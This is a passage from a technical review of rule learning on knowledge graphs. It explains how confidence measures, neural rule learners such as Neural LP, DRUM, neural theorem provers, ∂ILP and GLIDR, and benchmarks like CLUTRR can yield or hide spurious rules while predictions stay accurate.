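This is a closed-world measure, because every prediction that is missing from the graph counts as a failure. Galárraga and colleagues proposed a compromise, the partial completeness assumption. If the graph records at least one value of $r$ for $x$, they assume that it records all of them. If it records none, they assume nothing. Eiter, Soldà and Xia (2026), in *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping*, give the example of a graph in which Alice owns one house and Bob owns nothing. Any other house counts as not belonging to Alice, whereas Bob provides no counterexamples. The corresponding confidence is

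$$\text{conf}_{\text{PCA}} = \frac{\text{supp}}{\#\{(x,y) : B(x,y) \wedge \exists y'\, r(x,y')\}}$$

This example illustrates the two measures using the rule "produced by ← edited by, sibling" and a graph with five films. The last column shows the true facts, only some of which are in the graph.

| Film | Editor | Editor's sibling | Producer in the graph | Actual producer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Ben | Ben | Ben |
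| 2 | Ana | Ben | Ben | Ben |
| 3 | Ana | Ben | Ben | Ben |
| 4 | Carla | Dora | none | Emil |
| 5 | Farid | Gita | none | Hugo |

The rule makes five predictions, and three of them are in the graph, so its standard confidence is 3/5 = 0.6. The other measure excludes films 4 and 5 because they have no recorded producer, so the rule scores 3/3 = 1 even though it is wrong about both films.

If someone adds Emil to the graph as the producer of film 4, the PCA confidence falls to 3/4 and the standard confidence stays at 3/5. Before that, neither measure could be used to tell the rule from a completely correct one. A correct rule with five predictions, two of them missing from the graph and about films with no recorded producer, would also have a standard confidence of 0.6 and a PCA confidence of 1.

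The partial completeness assumption can also make correct predictions count as false. Many films have several producers. If Dora had co-produced film 4 but the graph listed only Emil, the prediction about Dora would be correct but would count as false.

Confidence also ignores how often a rule applies. Li, Wang and Cai (2025) point out in *MPRM* that standard confidence can be 1 when only one pair of entities satisfies the rule. In the five-film graph, all three successes come from the same two siblings, so they provide little independent evidence about editors in general.

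Eiter and colleagues compared ways of choosing rules from AnyBURL, a program that finds rules by sampling random walks through a graph. They kept the best 1% of its rules for WN18RR, a graph of relations between English words. The rules chosen by PCA confidence could derive the right answer to only 6.2% of the test questions, compared with 71.9% for the rules chosen by support. The few right answers that the high-confidence rules did derive tended to rank near the top. According to Eiter and colleagues, a rule can have a very high PCA confidence and still apply only a handful of times.

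Li and colleagues propose a measure that takes this into account. They start from every recorded fact with the head relation and calculate the probability that a random walk along the rule's body reaches a correct answer. Suppose the five films belong to a larger graph with 100 producer facts, each for a different film, and the rule succeeds only for films 1 to 3. Its score would be 3/100 = 0.03. The false rule would fall far down the ranking, but a true rule about an equally rare situation would also score 0.03.

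### The film rule in Freebase

The film rule comes from a real experiment. Khojasteh and colleagues ran AnyBURL on data from Freebase and obtained about 2 million rules. After they removed the rules that mention specific entities, about 53,000 remained. One of them was

$$\text{produced by}(X,Y) \leftarrow \text{edited by}(X,A),\ \text{sibling}(A,Y)$$

with a confidence of about 0.96. In other words, when a film's editor had a recorded sibling, that sibling was almost always a recorded producer of the film.

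Khojasteh and colleagues call the rule evidently incorrect. It is incorrect as a general statement about films, but its score may well describe the graph accurately. They don't report how many films support the rule, but their formula divides correct predictions by all predictions, so a score that rounds to 0.96 requires at least 23 predictions. A few teams of siblings who edit and produce their own films could supply that many. Freebase is also more likely to record that two people are siblings if both are well known, which would leave out most editors whose siblings work outside the film industry. Either explanation would make the rule reliable for the recorded cases even though it is useless for a typical editor.

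Another listed rule infers a film writer's gender from the composer's gender. This rule can score well even if the two are unrelated. If nine in ten writers and nine in ten composers are men, and they are paired at random, their genders will match 82% of the time. The rule about CEOs has the same weakness.

Freebase has no list of ground-truth rules, so the film rule is not spurious in the strict sense that applies to CLUTRR and GraphLog. It also didn't come from a neural learner. AnyBURL finds rules by search and counting, so its result shows that the data alone can produce a false rule with a high score. Khojasteh and colleagues later built a filter for implausible rules.

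### Learning what follows and learning which rules produce it

Even if none of these problems existed and a learner had the correct label for every fact it might have to predict, it still might not recover the true rules. The labels would determine exactly which facts follow from the true rules, but not necessarily the rules themselves.

Tiwari and colleagues make this distinction precise. They fix the background facts and a list of $N$ candidate rules, each of which the learner can switch on or off, giving $2^N$ possible rule sets. The content of a rule set is everything it derives from the background facts, and different rule sets can have the same content.

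Their smallest example has three facts, A, B and C, with A known to be true, and three candidate rules:

- rule 1: B ← A
- rule 2: C ← A
- rule 3: C ← B

The eight possible rule sets have only four contents between them:

| Facts that are true | Rules switched on |
|---|---|
| A | none, or 3 |
| A, B | 1 |
| A, C | 2, or 2 and 3 |
| A, B, C | 1 and 2, or 1 and 3, or all three |

Suppose the ground truth consists of rules 1 and 2, and a learner returns rules 1 and 3. The learner gets every answer right, but rule 3 is spurious by the earlier definition because it doesn't follow from rules 1 and 2. More labels can't show this, since the learner already has the correct value of all three facts.

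Only changing the background can separate these rule sets. If B is true and A is not, the ground truth derives nothing new, but rule 3 derives C. The results of Tiwari and colleagues hold for one fixed background at a time, so two rule sets with the same content may still derive different facts from a new graph. CLUTRR and GraphLog give each question its own graph, which excludes many false alternatives. But no number of training graphs can exclude a rule that fails only on graphs the generator never produces.

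In the Florentine network, the 40 candidate rules form about 1.1 trillion rule sets, but these have only 4,104 different contents. On average, about 268 million rule sets share each content. The code lengths that Tiwari and colleagues report imply that even the content with the fewest rule sets has about a million.

Learning the content was easier. With correct labels, a learner that predicted by majority vote among the remaining contents made an average of 5.3 mistakes before it identified the right one, and no more than 10 in any of 300 trials. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that a learner that gets feedback only on its predictions can never identify more than the content. When they trained a differentiable learner many times, it usually found the right content but rarely found the same rules twice.

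The content of a graph reveals less about its origin when many routes lead to the same conclusion. Tiwari and colleagues also studied a transitive relation, such as *ancestor*, where the learner knows the rule but not which basic facts someone entered. In large graphs with fewer than one basic fact per entity, the derived facts reveal the basic ones almost completely. In graphs with 1,000 entities and three basic facts per entity, about 97% of the information about which facts were entered is lost. Dense graphs are therefore good for making predictions, but they make it hard to work out which facts the predictions came from.

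When some labels are missing, a learner also needs an assumption about which rule sets are likely. Tiwari and colleagues compared two assumptions, one that all contents are equally likely and one that all rule sets are equally likely. They revealed 80% of the Florentine labels and measured the error on the rest in bits per fact, where guessing by coin toss gives an error of 1 bit. When they picked the true content at random from the 4,104, the first assumption had the lower error, at 0.79 bits against 0.98. When they picked the true rules at random, the second did, at 0.58 bits against 0.76. The right assumption therefore depended on how they had chosen the truth, which a learner couldn't determine from the revealed labels.

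Other rule learners also find rules that differ from the true ones but have the same consequences. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025) compares learned rules with the ground truth for systems of on/off variables that change over time. In one system, one true rule was "if variable 7 is on, variable 15 will be on". The learner instead found two narrower rules, one for when variable 10 is also on and one for when it is off, which together are equivalent to the true rule. In a different system, it made a real error by replacing two true rules with a single rule that was too general.

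*A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) measures how often such real errors occur. It tests a pretrained model on random rules with up to four alternative conditions, each combining one to three simpler ones. A learned rule counts as correct if it is logically equivalent to the true rule, even if it is worded differently. The model recovered 99.5% of the simplest rules and 24.0% of the most complex ones, yet its prediction accuracy stayed between 85% and 100%. Most of the complex rules it learned were therefore wrong on some inputs, but those inputs made up at most 15% of the test on average.

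## How neural training settles on an extra rule

When several rule sets fit the same examples, the learning method determines which one the user gets. R5 could learn a true rule or a spurious one depending on which two relations it merged first. Some learners that adjust continuous weights can't represent certain true rules without also giving weight to false ones. Others stop improving before they reach the true rules, or fit the data with a blend of rules that no ordinary program can reproduce.

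### One weight per relation and hop

Neural LP multiplies its attention weights along a rule's body, so the rule $h \leftarrow r_i, r_j$ has a confidence of $a_1^i a_2^j$, where the subscripts give the hop. With 20 relations and bodies of three, storing these weights takes 60 numbers for each head relation, while storing a separate confidence for each rule would take 8,000. *DRUM* (Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues, 2019) points out that a head relation usually has too few examples to fit a separate confidence for each rule.

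The drawback is that the learner can't set the confidences independently. Suppose that a head has exactly two true rules, one with the body A, B and the other with the body C, D. To give both rules some confidence, the learner needs weight on A and C at the first hop and on B and D at the second. It then also gives confidence to the mixed bodies A, D and C, B, because

$$(a_1^A a_2^B)(a_1^C a_2^D) = (a_1^A a_2^D)(a_1^C a_2^B)$$

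The confidences of the two true rules have the same product as those of the two mixed rules, so the mixed rules cannot both score lower than the weaker true rule. If the weights at each hop add up to one, the highest confidence that both true rules can have at once is 0.25. They reach it only when each of the four relations has a weight of 0.5, which also gives both mixed rules a confidence of 0.25.

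Take two rules about uncles: a mother's brother is an uncle, and an aunt's husband is an uncle. Suppose that 60% of the uncles in the training data fit only the first rule and 40% fit only the second, and that training maximises the average logarithm of the right answer's score. The best weights are then 0.6 for *mother* and 0.4 for *aunt* at the first hop, and 0.6 for *brother* and 0.4 for *husband* at the second. This gives four rules:

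| | brother (0.6) | husband (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| mother (0.6) | 0.36, true | 0.24, false |
| aunt (0.4) | 0.24, sometimes false | 0.16, true |

The rule that a mother's husband is an uncle now ranks above the true rule about an aunt's husband. An aunt's brother is often an uncle but can also be the father. Neural LP trains only on positive examples, so nothing directly penalizes it for labelling a father as an uncle.

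If training maximised the plain sum of the scores instead, the best choice would be to put all the weight on *mother* and *brother*. That would remove both mixed rules, but also the true rule about an aunt's husband.

Mixing rules does no harm when the resulting rules are also true. For example, an uncle's son and an aunt's daughter are both cousins, and so are an uncle's daughter and an aunt's son.

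### The rank-one limit and DRUM's remedy

Sadeghian and colleagues describe this limit in terms of rank. The table above can be extended to all relations, with a row for each first relation and a column for each second one. A single product always gives a table whose rows are multiples of one another, so the table has rank one. The two uncle rules need positive numbers in two opposite corners and zeros in the other two, which gives a table of rank two. Longer rule bodies need a table with more dimensions, but the limit is the same.

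They also prove that any two rules of the maximum length are connected by a chain of other rules, where each rule differs from the next in one body relation and none has lower confidence than the weaker of the original two. Replacing each original rule's relations one at a time with the highest-weighted relation for that hop produces the chain. No replacement can lower the product of the weights, and both rules eventually become the same top-scoring rule. If a head has only two true rules, with three relations each and none in common, the learner must therefore give two or more false rules at least as much confidence as the weaker true one.

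Sadeghian and colleagues looked for such rules in the Family dataset, which has 12 relations and about 3,000 people. Neural LP's top rule for *son* was correct: a son's brother is a son. Its second rule was

$$\text{brother}(B,A) \rightarrow \text{son}(B,A)$$

which turns everyone's brother into their son. They attribute its high rank to the relation *brother*, which it shares with the top rule. Strictly speaking, their theorem covers only Neural LP's longest rules and this one is shorter, but the same weight on *brother* can raise both. Two of the top three rules were wrong for *son*, and two of the top three were wrong for *wife*.

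DRUM, the system they propose, adds up several products, each with its own weights:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{L} \prod_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{k} a_{j,t}^k\, M_{R_k}$$

Two products can avoid the uncle problem, because one can put all its weight on *mother* and *brother* and the other on *aunt* and *husband*. In the same way, $r$ products can represent any $r$ rules, with any confidences, without adding extra rules. Suitable weights therefore exist, but training still has to find them, and a relation may have more true rules than the three or four products that Sadeghian and colleagues used.

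On the Family data, with up to three relations per body, Neural LP ranked the right answer first for 80% of the test questions. DRUM did so for 85% with one product and 91% with four. To assess the rules themselves, two computer science students went down each system's ranked list until they found a rule they considered wrong. They didn't know which system had produced which list. These are the numbers of correct rules before the first error:

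| Head relation | Neural LP | DRUM |
|---|---|---|
| father | 2 | 5 |
| sister | 3 | 10 |
| uncle | 6 | 6 |

This is a small test, with two raters and three relations, and it leaves out everything after the first error. DRUM's printed rules for other relations also have exceptions. Its top rule for *brother* is roughly that an uncle's nephew is a brother, but the nephew could also be a cousin.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2021) later built a system that sums three products and still found incorrect rules near the top of its lists. One was that the wife of someone's wife is that person's mother, and another was that the mother of someone's brother is that person's uncle. Wei and colleagues attribute these errors to the shared weights. If *brother* has a high weight at the first hop because a brother of someone's son is also that person's son, the rule that a brother of someone's sister is that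 person's son can score well too.

They also found that a high limit on rule length makes extra rules more likely. With up to four relations in a rule's body, a learner can connect a boy to his sibling by going from the boy to his mother, back to the boy, to his mother again and then to her other child. They call this rule possible but meaningless. The first and last steps would have been enough.

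### Following only the best proof

Neural theorem provers, another design from 2017, represent every relation and entity by a vector. They also start with blank rules such as "B ← A", in which A and B have their own vectors. Training is supposed to move these vectors close to those of real relations, for example A to *has a brother* and B to *has a sibling*.

To prove a fact, the system works backwards and matches the fact with known facts or with the heads of rules. The two sides of a match don't have to be identical. A match scores lower the further apart the two vectors are, and the score of a proof is that of its worst match:

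$$\rho = \min_{u} \exp\left(-\lVert \theta_{u} - \theta'_{u} \rVert\right)$$

Here $u$ runs over the matches in the proof, and $\theta_u$ and $\theta'_u$ are the two vectors in match $u$. A fact's score is the score of its best proof, so each training step changes only the two vectors in the worst match of that proof.

de Jong and Sha (2019), in *Neural Theorem Provers Do Not Learn Rules Without Exploration*, use a simple example to explain how this goes wrong. The data record that Emily has a brother and that she has a sibling, and the system tries to prove the second fact from the first. It can use the blank rule, or it can match *has a sibling* directly with *has a brother*, as if they were the same relation.

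Suppose the random starting vectors give the direct match a score of 0.5 and the proof with the rule a score of 0.4. Training then moves the vectors of the two relations closer together, which raises the score of the direct match. The rule's vectors don't change, so its proof still scores lower the next time. This is a poor local optimum, because small changes to the higher-scoring proof improve the score but never lead to the rule. The distance between two vectors is also the same in both directions, so the direct match supports the false rule that anyone with a sibling has a brother as strongly as the true rule that anyone with a brother has a sibling.

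To find out how often this happens, de Jong and Sha generated random facts about five relations and built one true rule into each dataset. The rules combine conditions on the same entity, or on the same pair of entities, instead of steps along a path. Each of the 50 runs started with three blank rules of the right shape. De Jong and Sha measured rule recall and, separately, how well the system distinguished true facts from false ones, using ROC-AUC. This is the probability that a random true fact scores higher than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

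| Body of the true rule | Recall, original | ROC-AUC, original | Recall, more exploration | ROC-AUC, more exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One condition on an entity | 0.48 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| One condition on a pair | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Two conditions on an entity | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Two conditions on a pair | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Three conditions on an entity | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.93 |

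When the true rule had two conditions, the original method almost never found it, yet its predictions were far better than chance. De Jong and Sha suggest that direct matches may be the reason, and a short calculation supports this. Suppose the true rule is "r0 ← r1, r2", where r1 and r2 each hold for half of the entities. Matching r0 directly with r1 amounts to using the extra rule "r0 ← r1". The test facts all follow from the true rule, so r1 holds in every one of them, but it holds in only a third of the false facts. The extra rule would therefore rank the true fact higher two-thirds of the time and tie them otherwise. Counting each tie as half a success gives a ROC-AUC of 0.83, compared with a measured 0.81. For rules about pairs, where each relation holds a quarter of the time, the same calculation gives 0.90, compared with a measured 0.89.

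When de Jong and Sha added data by increasing the number of entities from 50 to 800, recall for rules with two conditions rose only from 0 to 0.02. When they instead took the blank rule closest to the true one and halved the distance between the two rules' vectors before training, recall rose from 0 to 0.90. The data therefore contained enough information to learn the rule, but training from a random start usually didn't find it.

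Increasing the number of blank rules from three to 50 didn't solve the problem either. Recall for two-condition rules rose from 0 to 0.06, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which falls when wrong rules rank highly, dropped from 0.39 to 0.09.

The version with more exploration, in the last two columns of the table, updates the two best proofs instead of one. It also ensures that the update includes both proofs with a rule and proofs without one. For two-condition rules, recall was 0.16 or below with either change alone and 0.92 with both. Recall fell to 0.47 when de Jong and Sha built two such rules into the data instead of one.

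### Solutions that need soft truth values

∂ILP builds on an older method in which every candidate clause has an on/off switch and a solver looks for a setting that fits the examples. Evans and Grefenstette replaced the switches with continuous weights that gradient descent could adjust. Most settings of the weights blend many programs instead of selecting one, as the switches did. A blend can fit every example even if the program made from its highest-weighted clauses does not.

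Suppose that ∂ILP gives the correct definition, "grandson ← son, son", a weight of 0.2. It gives the remaining 0.8 to a useless definition whose body never occurs in the data. In every round of forward chaining, the correct definition supports each true grandson fact with a strength of 0.2. ∂ILP combines this with the fact's previous truth value $x$ as if the two were independent chances:

$$x \;\mapsto\; x + 0.2 - 0.2x$$

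After $n$ rounds the truth value is $1 - 0.8^n$, which is 0.2 after one round, 0.36 after two and 0.996 after 25. With 25 rounds, every grandson in the data has a value close to 1 and everyone else has a value of zero, so training has almost nothing left to correct. But extracting the highest-weighted definition gives the useless one, which derives no grandsons. The blend's output also depends on the number of rounds. After three rounds the truth value would be only 0.49, and a threshold of 0.5 would reject every grandson.

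*Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming in High-Dimensional Space* (Purgał, Cerna and Kaliszyk, 2022) calls results "fuzzy solutions" when they predict correctly with soft truth values but their highest-weighted clauses fail under ordinary logic. The paper compares ∂ILP with its own modified version of the system on 17 tasks. The modified version keeps the larger of the two truth values after each round, so the value in the example would stay at 0.2 however long the system ran. It also stores a weight for each literal (each condition in a clause) instead of for each pair of clauses, which takes far less memory and leaves room for up to 150 invented relations.

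They checked each run on both the training and the test examples, first with soft truth values and then with ordinary logic. This table gives the percentage of runs that were correct on a selection of the tasks:

| System and task | Training, soft | Training, ordinary | Test, soft | Test, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∂ILP, undirected edge | 100 | 19 | 100 | 19 |
| ∂ILP, connected nodes | 100 | 24 | 100 | 24 |
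| ∂ILP, even numbers | 94 | 70 | 94 | 70 |
| Modified, even numbers | 99 | 92 | 99 | 92 |
| Modified, grandparent | 94 | 92 | 38 | 38 |
| Modified, node on a cycle | 100 | 90 | 19 | 19 |

For ∂ILP, the losses come from turning the weights into a program. On the task of recognising an undirected edge, all runs gave correct answers with soft truth values, but only 19% produced a program that was correct under ordinary logic. Purgał and colleagues write that fuzzy solutions typically generalise worse. In these three rows, however, the fuzzy solutions did as well on the test as in training, so a user who looked only at the predictions would have had no reason to suspect the extracted rules.

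These results come from a harder setting than the original ∂ILP experiments. Evans and Grefenstette tailored ∂ILP's templates to the structure of each solution, which excluded many unwanted programs in advance. Purgał and colleagues used one general template for every definition.

The last two rows show a different problem, one not caused by soft truth values. In the grandparent task, 92% of the runs produced an ordinary program that was correct on all the training examples, but only 38% produced one that was also correct on the test. More than half of the runs therefore produced a program that fit the training examples but failed the test.

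### Memorising through invented relations

Invented relations make one such failure easy to construct. Purgał and colleagues illustrate it with the familiar task of defining the even numbers, training on numbers up to 10. The intended solution is a recursive definition in which zero is even and any number two above an even number is even.

But a learner with enough invented relations can store the answers. It can define one relation that holds only for 1 (the number after zero), another that holds only for 2 (the number after 1), and so on up to 10, and then define a number as even if it is 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Because each definition has only two clauses, joining these six cases takes four more invented relations. That makes 14 in total, and the modified system had up to 150.

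Such a program satisfies the ILP definition on the training data. Its rules are extra rules but not spurious ones, because everything it derives is true and its only errors are omissions, such as failing to classify 12 as even. Purgał and colleagues therefore tested every solution on numbers up to 20. They argued that a program storing much longer lists would have to be very large and so would be unlikely to turn up.

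The researchers say the system could memorise the even numbers, but the results suggest that it rarely did. The share of runs with a correct ordinary program was 92% both in training and on the test. The researchers think short, exact solutions may be more common among all the possible ones. The learner generalised less well on multiples of five when it had extra background facts, with 97% of runs correct in training and 77% on the test.

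Allowing fewer invented relations would make memorisation harder, but would also make the right program harder to find. For multiples of six, Purgał and colleagues ran the system 10,000 times with three invented relations and never got a correct program. The system succeeded in 0.11% of 10,000 runs with five invented relations, and in 60% of 100 runs with 50.

### Alternatives that share the weight

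More recent learners still produce imperfect rules when several alternatives share a fixed total weight. *GLIDR* (Johnson, Kerce and Fekri, 2025) presents a system whose rules can contain branches and cycles as well as simple paths. Each pair of variables in a rule has a slot with a weight for every relation, and the weights in a slot add up to one. One of these relations always holds, so choosing it leaves the slot effectively empty.

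During training, each slot holds a blend of relations. To extract a rule, Johnson and colleagues keep the relations that make up the top 25% of a slot's weight. If that includes more than one relation, they join them with "or". From the Family data they obtained this rule:

$$\text{niece}(X,Y) \leftarrow \text{niece}(X,Z) \wedge (\text{aunt}(Y,X) \vee \text{uncle}(Y,X)) \wedge \text{brother}(Y,Z)$$

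Under this rule, X is Y's niece if X is the niece of some Z, Y is X's aunt or uncle, and Y is Z's brother. The last condition excludes every aunt, so the word "aunt" in the rule has no effect. The rule also misses any uncle whose only sibling is X's parent, because then no suitable Z exists. Its conclusions are correct, but it covers only some nieces.

Johnson and colleagues explain that "Y is X's aunt or uncle" covers every niece but also every nephew. The condition that X is somebody's niece excludes the nephews. These two conditions would already make a good rule, and the condition about the brother only narrows it.

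The better rule scores poorly in training because *aunt* and *uncle* have to share the weight of one slot. If each has a weight of 0.5, a pair of people that fits only one gets 0.5 from that slot. GLIDR scores a rule no higher than its weakest part, so the whole rule can't exceed 0.5 either. A rule that puts all the weight on *uncle* can score 1 for uncles, but it doesn't cover aunts. Johnson and colleagues read the extracted rule as a compromise between an uncle rule and an aunt rule, and suggest that future systems could handle "or" more explicitly.

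If the weights have converged so that almost all of a slot's weight is on one relation, the extracted rule behaves much like the trained model. If the weight is spread over several relations, the result depends on the extraction method, and none of the methods that Johnson and colleagues tried worked best for every rule.

Tiwari and colleagues assessed a learner's predictions and its final program separately. In the style of ∂ILP, they gave each of the 40 candidate rules in the Florentine marriage network its own continuous weight. They then trained the learner on 150 labels, some of them wrong. It predicted as accurately as their own method, which weights whole contents (the sets of facts that rule sets derive) instead of individual rules.

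They then rounded the learner's weights to switch each rule fully on or off. When 10% of the labels were wrong, the resulting program misclassified 5.4% of the families, or about one family in a network of 15. When 20% were wrong, it misclassified 13.8%, or about two families. The best content found by their own method misclassified 0.0% and 1.6%, respectively.

Tiwari and colleagues attribute the errors to the many rule sets with the same content. The evidence is split among them, so the learner can predict well without giving any one rule a decisive weight. Suppose the mark can reach a family through two marriages, and both rules have a weight of 0.4. If the learner combines them as independent probabilities, the family has a truth value of $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$, and the learner correctly predicts that it is marked. Rounding sets both weights to 0, so the learner then predicts that the family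 is unmarked.

Rounding can also add false conclusions. If the mark must pass through two marriages in a row to reach a family, and each rule has a weight of 0.6, that family's truth value is $0.6^2 = 0.36$. The learner correctly leaves the family unmarked, but rounding switches both rules on, so the program marks it.

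## Why a spurious rule can answer correctly, and where it stops doing so

Even a program with no soft weights left in it can contain a spurious rule and still answer every test question correctly. Consider the rule

$$\text{uncle} \leftarrow \text{sister},\ \text{uncle}$$

or, in words, "a sister's uncle is my uncle". Suppose the ground truth derives an uncle only as a mother's or father's brother. If all we know is that Lena is Tom's sister and Karl is Lena's uncle, the ground truth derives nothing about Tom and Karl, so the rule is spurious. It never fails for full siblings, who have the same parents and therefore the same uncles. But if Lena and Tom have only their mother in common, and Karl is the brother of Lena's father, then Karl isn't Tom's uncle.

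### Counting the right answers

Suppose a test has 100 questions with the path *sister, uncle*. In 90 of them the siblings share both parents, and in the other 10 they share only one. In 5 of those 10, the uncle is a brother of the shared parent.

| | Questions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sister | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Half-sister, uncle is the shared parent's brother | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Half-sister, uncle is the other parent's brother | 5 | 0 | 5 |
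| Total | 100 | 95 | 5 |

The rule scores 95%, so a learner could easily miss its defect. If 20 training examples come from the same mix of families, there is a 36% chance ($0.95^{20}$) that none of them is a counterexample.

We can learn little about the rule from its score unless we also know which families are in the test. The rule would score 100% if the test had only full siblings, and 0% if it had only half-sisters whose uncles come from the other side.

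CLUTRR's families are close to the first case, because its rules ignore half-siblings. In *Less but Sufficient*, Jwa, Oh and colleagues (2026) looked for CLUTRR questions whose labels aren't settled by real kinship, including those that rely on a sibling rule that fails for half-siblings. Their strictest subset has 330 questions, compared with 4,361 in their full CLUTRR test. Most of the benchmark therefore can't show whether a learned rule holds for families in general or only for CLUTRR's families.

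### Other routes to a right answer

The uncle rule is usually right because the siblings usually have the same parents, which makes its head true. A spurious rule can also go unnoticed because it is never used. If no test path contains *sister, uncle*, and no derivation produces that pair at an intermediate step, the rule could have any head without changing any answers.

Sometimes the spurious rule does apply, but a true rule also gives the same answer. Suppose the question about Tom and Karl also includes the facts that Lena's mother is Maria and that Karl is Maria's brother. The ground-truth rules can then derive that Maria is Tom's mother and Karl is his uncle. A program that derives everything it can will reach the same conclusion twice, so deleting the spurious rule would not change the answer. The rule still isn't strictly redundant, because it would add conclusions in a graph without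 Maria.

Errors in the test labels can also hide a spurious rule's mistakes if the training labels contain the same errors. This apparently would have happened in GraphLog, where R5's extra rule led to the official answer r5 and the ground truth did not. CLUTRR has a milder version of the problem. *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (Minervini, Riedel and colleagues, 2020) lists a sample of the rules that its neural theorem prover learned from CLUTRR. One is that if Y is the uncle of X's child, then X and Y are siblings. This is wrong whenever the uncle is the brother of the child's other parent. But CLUTRR's own rule "sister ← daughter, aunt" has the same defect, so the corresponding answers count as correct.

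Two false rules can also cancel each other out. Since the label of a long path doesn't fix its intermediate relations, a learner could reduce *son, brother, son* with these two rules:

- niece ← brother, son
- grandson ← son, niece

A brother's son is a nephew, and a son's niece is normally a granddaughter, so both rules are wrong, but together they correctly give *grandson*. *Niece* is only a code for the intermediate step. A question about the path *brother, son* alone would expose the first rule's error, but a test with only the longer path would not. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) reports codes of this kind in an experiment on story text.

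Finally, the scoring method can hide a false conclusion. In many tests on knowledge graphs, a system ranks candidate answers and is scored only on how high the right one comes. The learner discussed earlier gave the rule "a mother's brother is an uncle" a confidence of 0.36 and the false rule "a mother's husband is an uncle" a confidence of 0.24. When asked for the uncle of a child whose mother has a brother, it ranks the brother first and the child's father second, and receives a perfect score. If the child's only uncle is the husband of the mother's sister, he scores 0.16 and comes second, behind the father. This still counts as a success under Hits@10, a common measure that requires only that the right answer be in the top ten. Soft truth values can similarly hide a faulty program, as the fuzzy solutions of ∂ILP showed.

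Hits@10 may be too coarse to reflect a large change in the rules. *Systematic Relational Reasoning with Epistemic Graph Neural Networks* (Khalid and Schockaert, 2024) reprints Hits@10 scores for Neural LP and DRUM on eight datasets, where each right answer is ranked against 50 wrong ones. The two systems have identical scores on seven datasets and differ by 0.2 points on the eighth, although DRUM was designed to avoid the false rules that Neural LP inevitably learns. The scores don't show which rules either system learned, so the rules may have been equally good on these datasets.

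### Why longer chains expose extra rules

A path of two relations allows only one merge, and the question states both relations that make up the rule's body. On a longer path, a program also has to merge relations it derived, which creates rule bodies that the short examples never contained.

CLUTRR gives a rough idea of how many rule bodies the training data can leave untested. *Graph-to-Table Interfaces Control Relational Generalisation* (2026) describes the version of the benchmark whose training stories have two or three relations. In its encoding of that version, 14 relations can label an arrow, but 18 can be the answer to a question, so at least four relations occur only as conclusions. Deriving each of these takes at least two arrows, so a body made up of two of them requires a path of at least four. There are at least 16 such bodies, and the training stories contain no evidence about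 any of them.

The number of possible derivations also grows quickly. A path of $k$ relations has

$$\frac{1}{k}\binom{2k-2}{k-1}$$

merge orders, which is one of the Catalan numbers. Each order consists of $k-1$ merges, but different orders involve different ones. A merge combines two neighbouring stretches of the path, so choosing a merge means choosing three of the $k+1$ entities on the path: the start, the meeting point and the end. This gives $\binom{k+1}{3}$ possible merges in total.

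| Relations in the path | Merge orders | Merges in one order | Possible merges in all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| 10 | 4,862 | 9 | 165 |

R5 follows one order at a time, so on a long path it may merge the relations in an order where a spurious rule never applies. A program that uses forward chaining explores all the orders at once. If a spurious rule applies to any of the 165 merges, the program will draw the false conclusion and may derive others from it.

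A program can also get stuck more easily on longer paths, as the one with the son's nephew did. Khalid and Schockaert give the example of a path from a person to their father, his father, his brother, the brother's daughter, her brother and his mother. Merging the relations from left to right produces what they call a *great-cousin*, a relation that may never have come up in training. Starting instead with the part of the path from the father onwards gives the father's aunt, who is the person's great-aunt.

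They tested how much this matters with their own graph neural network, EpiGNN, which tracks how likely each possible relation between two entities is. The full network works from both ends of the path and combines the results at every entity in between. On CLUTRR stories with ten relations, it answered 99% correctly, compared with 82% for a version that worked only from the front.

### An estimate and its limits

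Suppose each merge has a probability $q$ of going wrong, independently of the others. The probability that a derivation contains no wrong merge is then

$$(1-q)^{k-1}$$

With $q = 0.02$ this is 98% for two relations, 94% for four and 83% for ten, so an error rate that is hard to notice on short stories becomes obvious on long ones. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), a paper on neural networks that reason in repeated steps, similarly estimates that if each hop succeeds with probability $p$, the success rate for five hops falls roughly as $p^5$. This estimate holds only if later steps don't selectively repair earlier errors.

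Independence is a poor assumption for rule errors. If a program uses "a sister's uncle is my uncle" twice in the same family of half-siblings, both uses may fail for the same reason. At one extreme, all the errors occur in the same 2% of stories, and 98% of derivations are error-free even with ten relations. At the other, no story contains more than one error, and $1 - 9 \times 0.02 = 82\%$ of derivations are error-free. The estimate of 83% is therefore close to the lowest possible share, as long as $q$ is 0.02 at every merge.

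A bigger problem is that $q$ can increase with length. It may be 0.02 on short paths, where the training data covered nearly every body, and much higher on long paths, where more of the bodies are unfamiliar. If it rises to 0.1, the estimate for ten relations falls from 83% to 39%. Measuring $q$ only on short examples can't rule out such an increase.

The formula can also underestimate how often the answers are correct. It gives the probability that a derivation contains no errors, but two errors may cancel out, and a program that gets stuck on one derivation or assigns it low confidence may find a better one. A program that draws every possible conclusion, however, performs more than nine merges.

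### Five designs, one list of rules

Mohsenvand's experiment on CLUTRR's family graphs, published in November 2026, directly measures how extra rules affect accuracy on longer chains. The network has an on/off bit for every relation between every ordered pair of people. In each round, it checks every path between each pair that goes through a third person. If the relations on the path's two legs match the body of a rule, it switches on the pair's bit for the relation in the rule's head. The network therefore explores all the merge orders.

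The network learns its rules from the answers alone. With 20 relations, there are $20^3 = 8{,}000$ possible rules with two relations in the body, and 62 of them belong to the benchmark. CLUTRR's published list has only 16 rules. The count here is higher presumably because the network uses gendered relations. For example, the rule that a child's child is a grandchild becomes four rules about sons and daughters.

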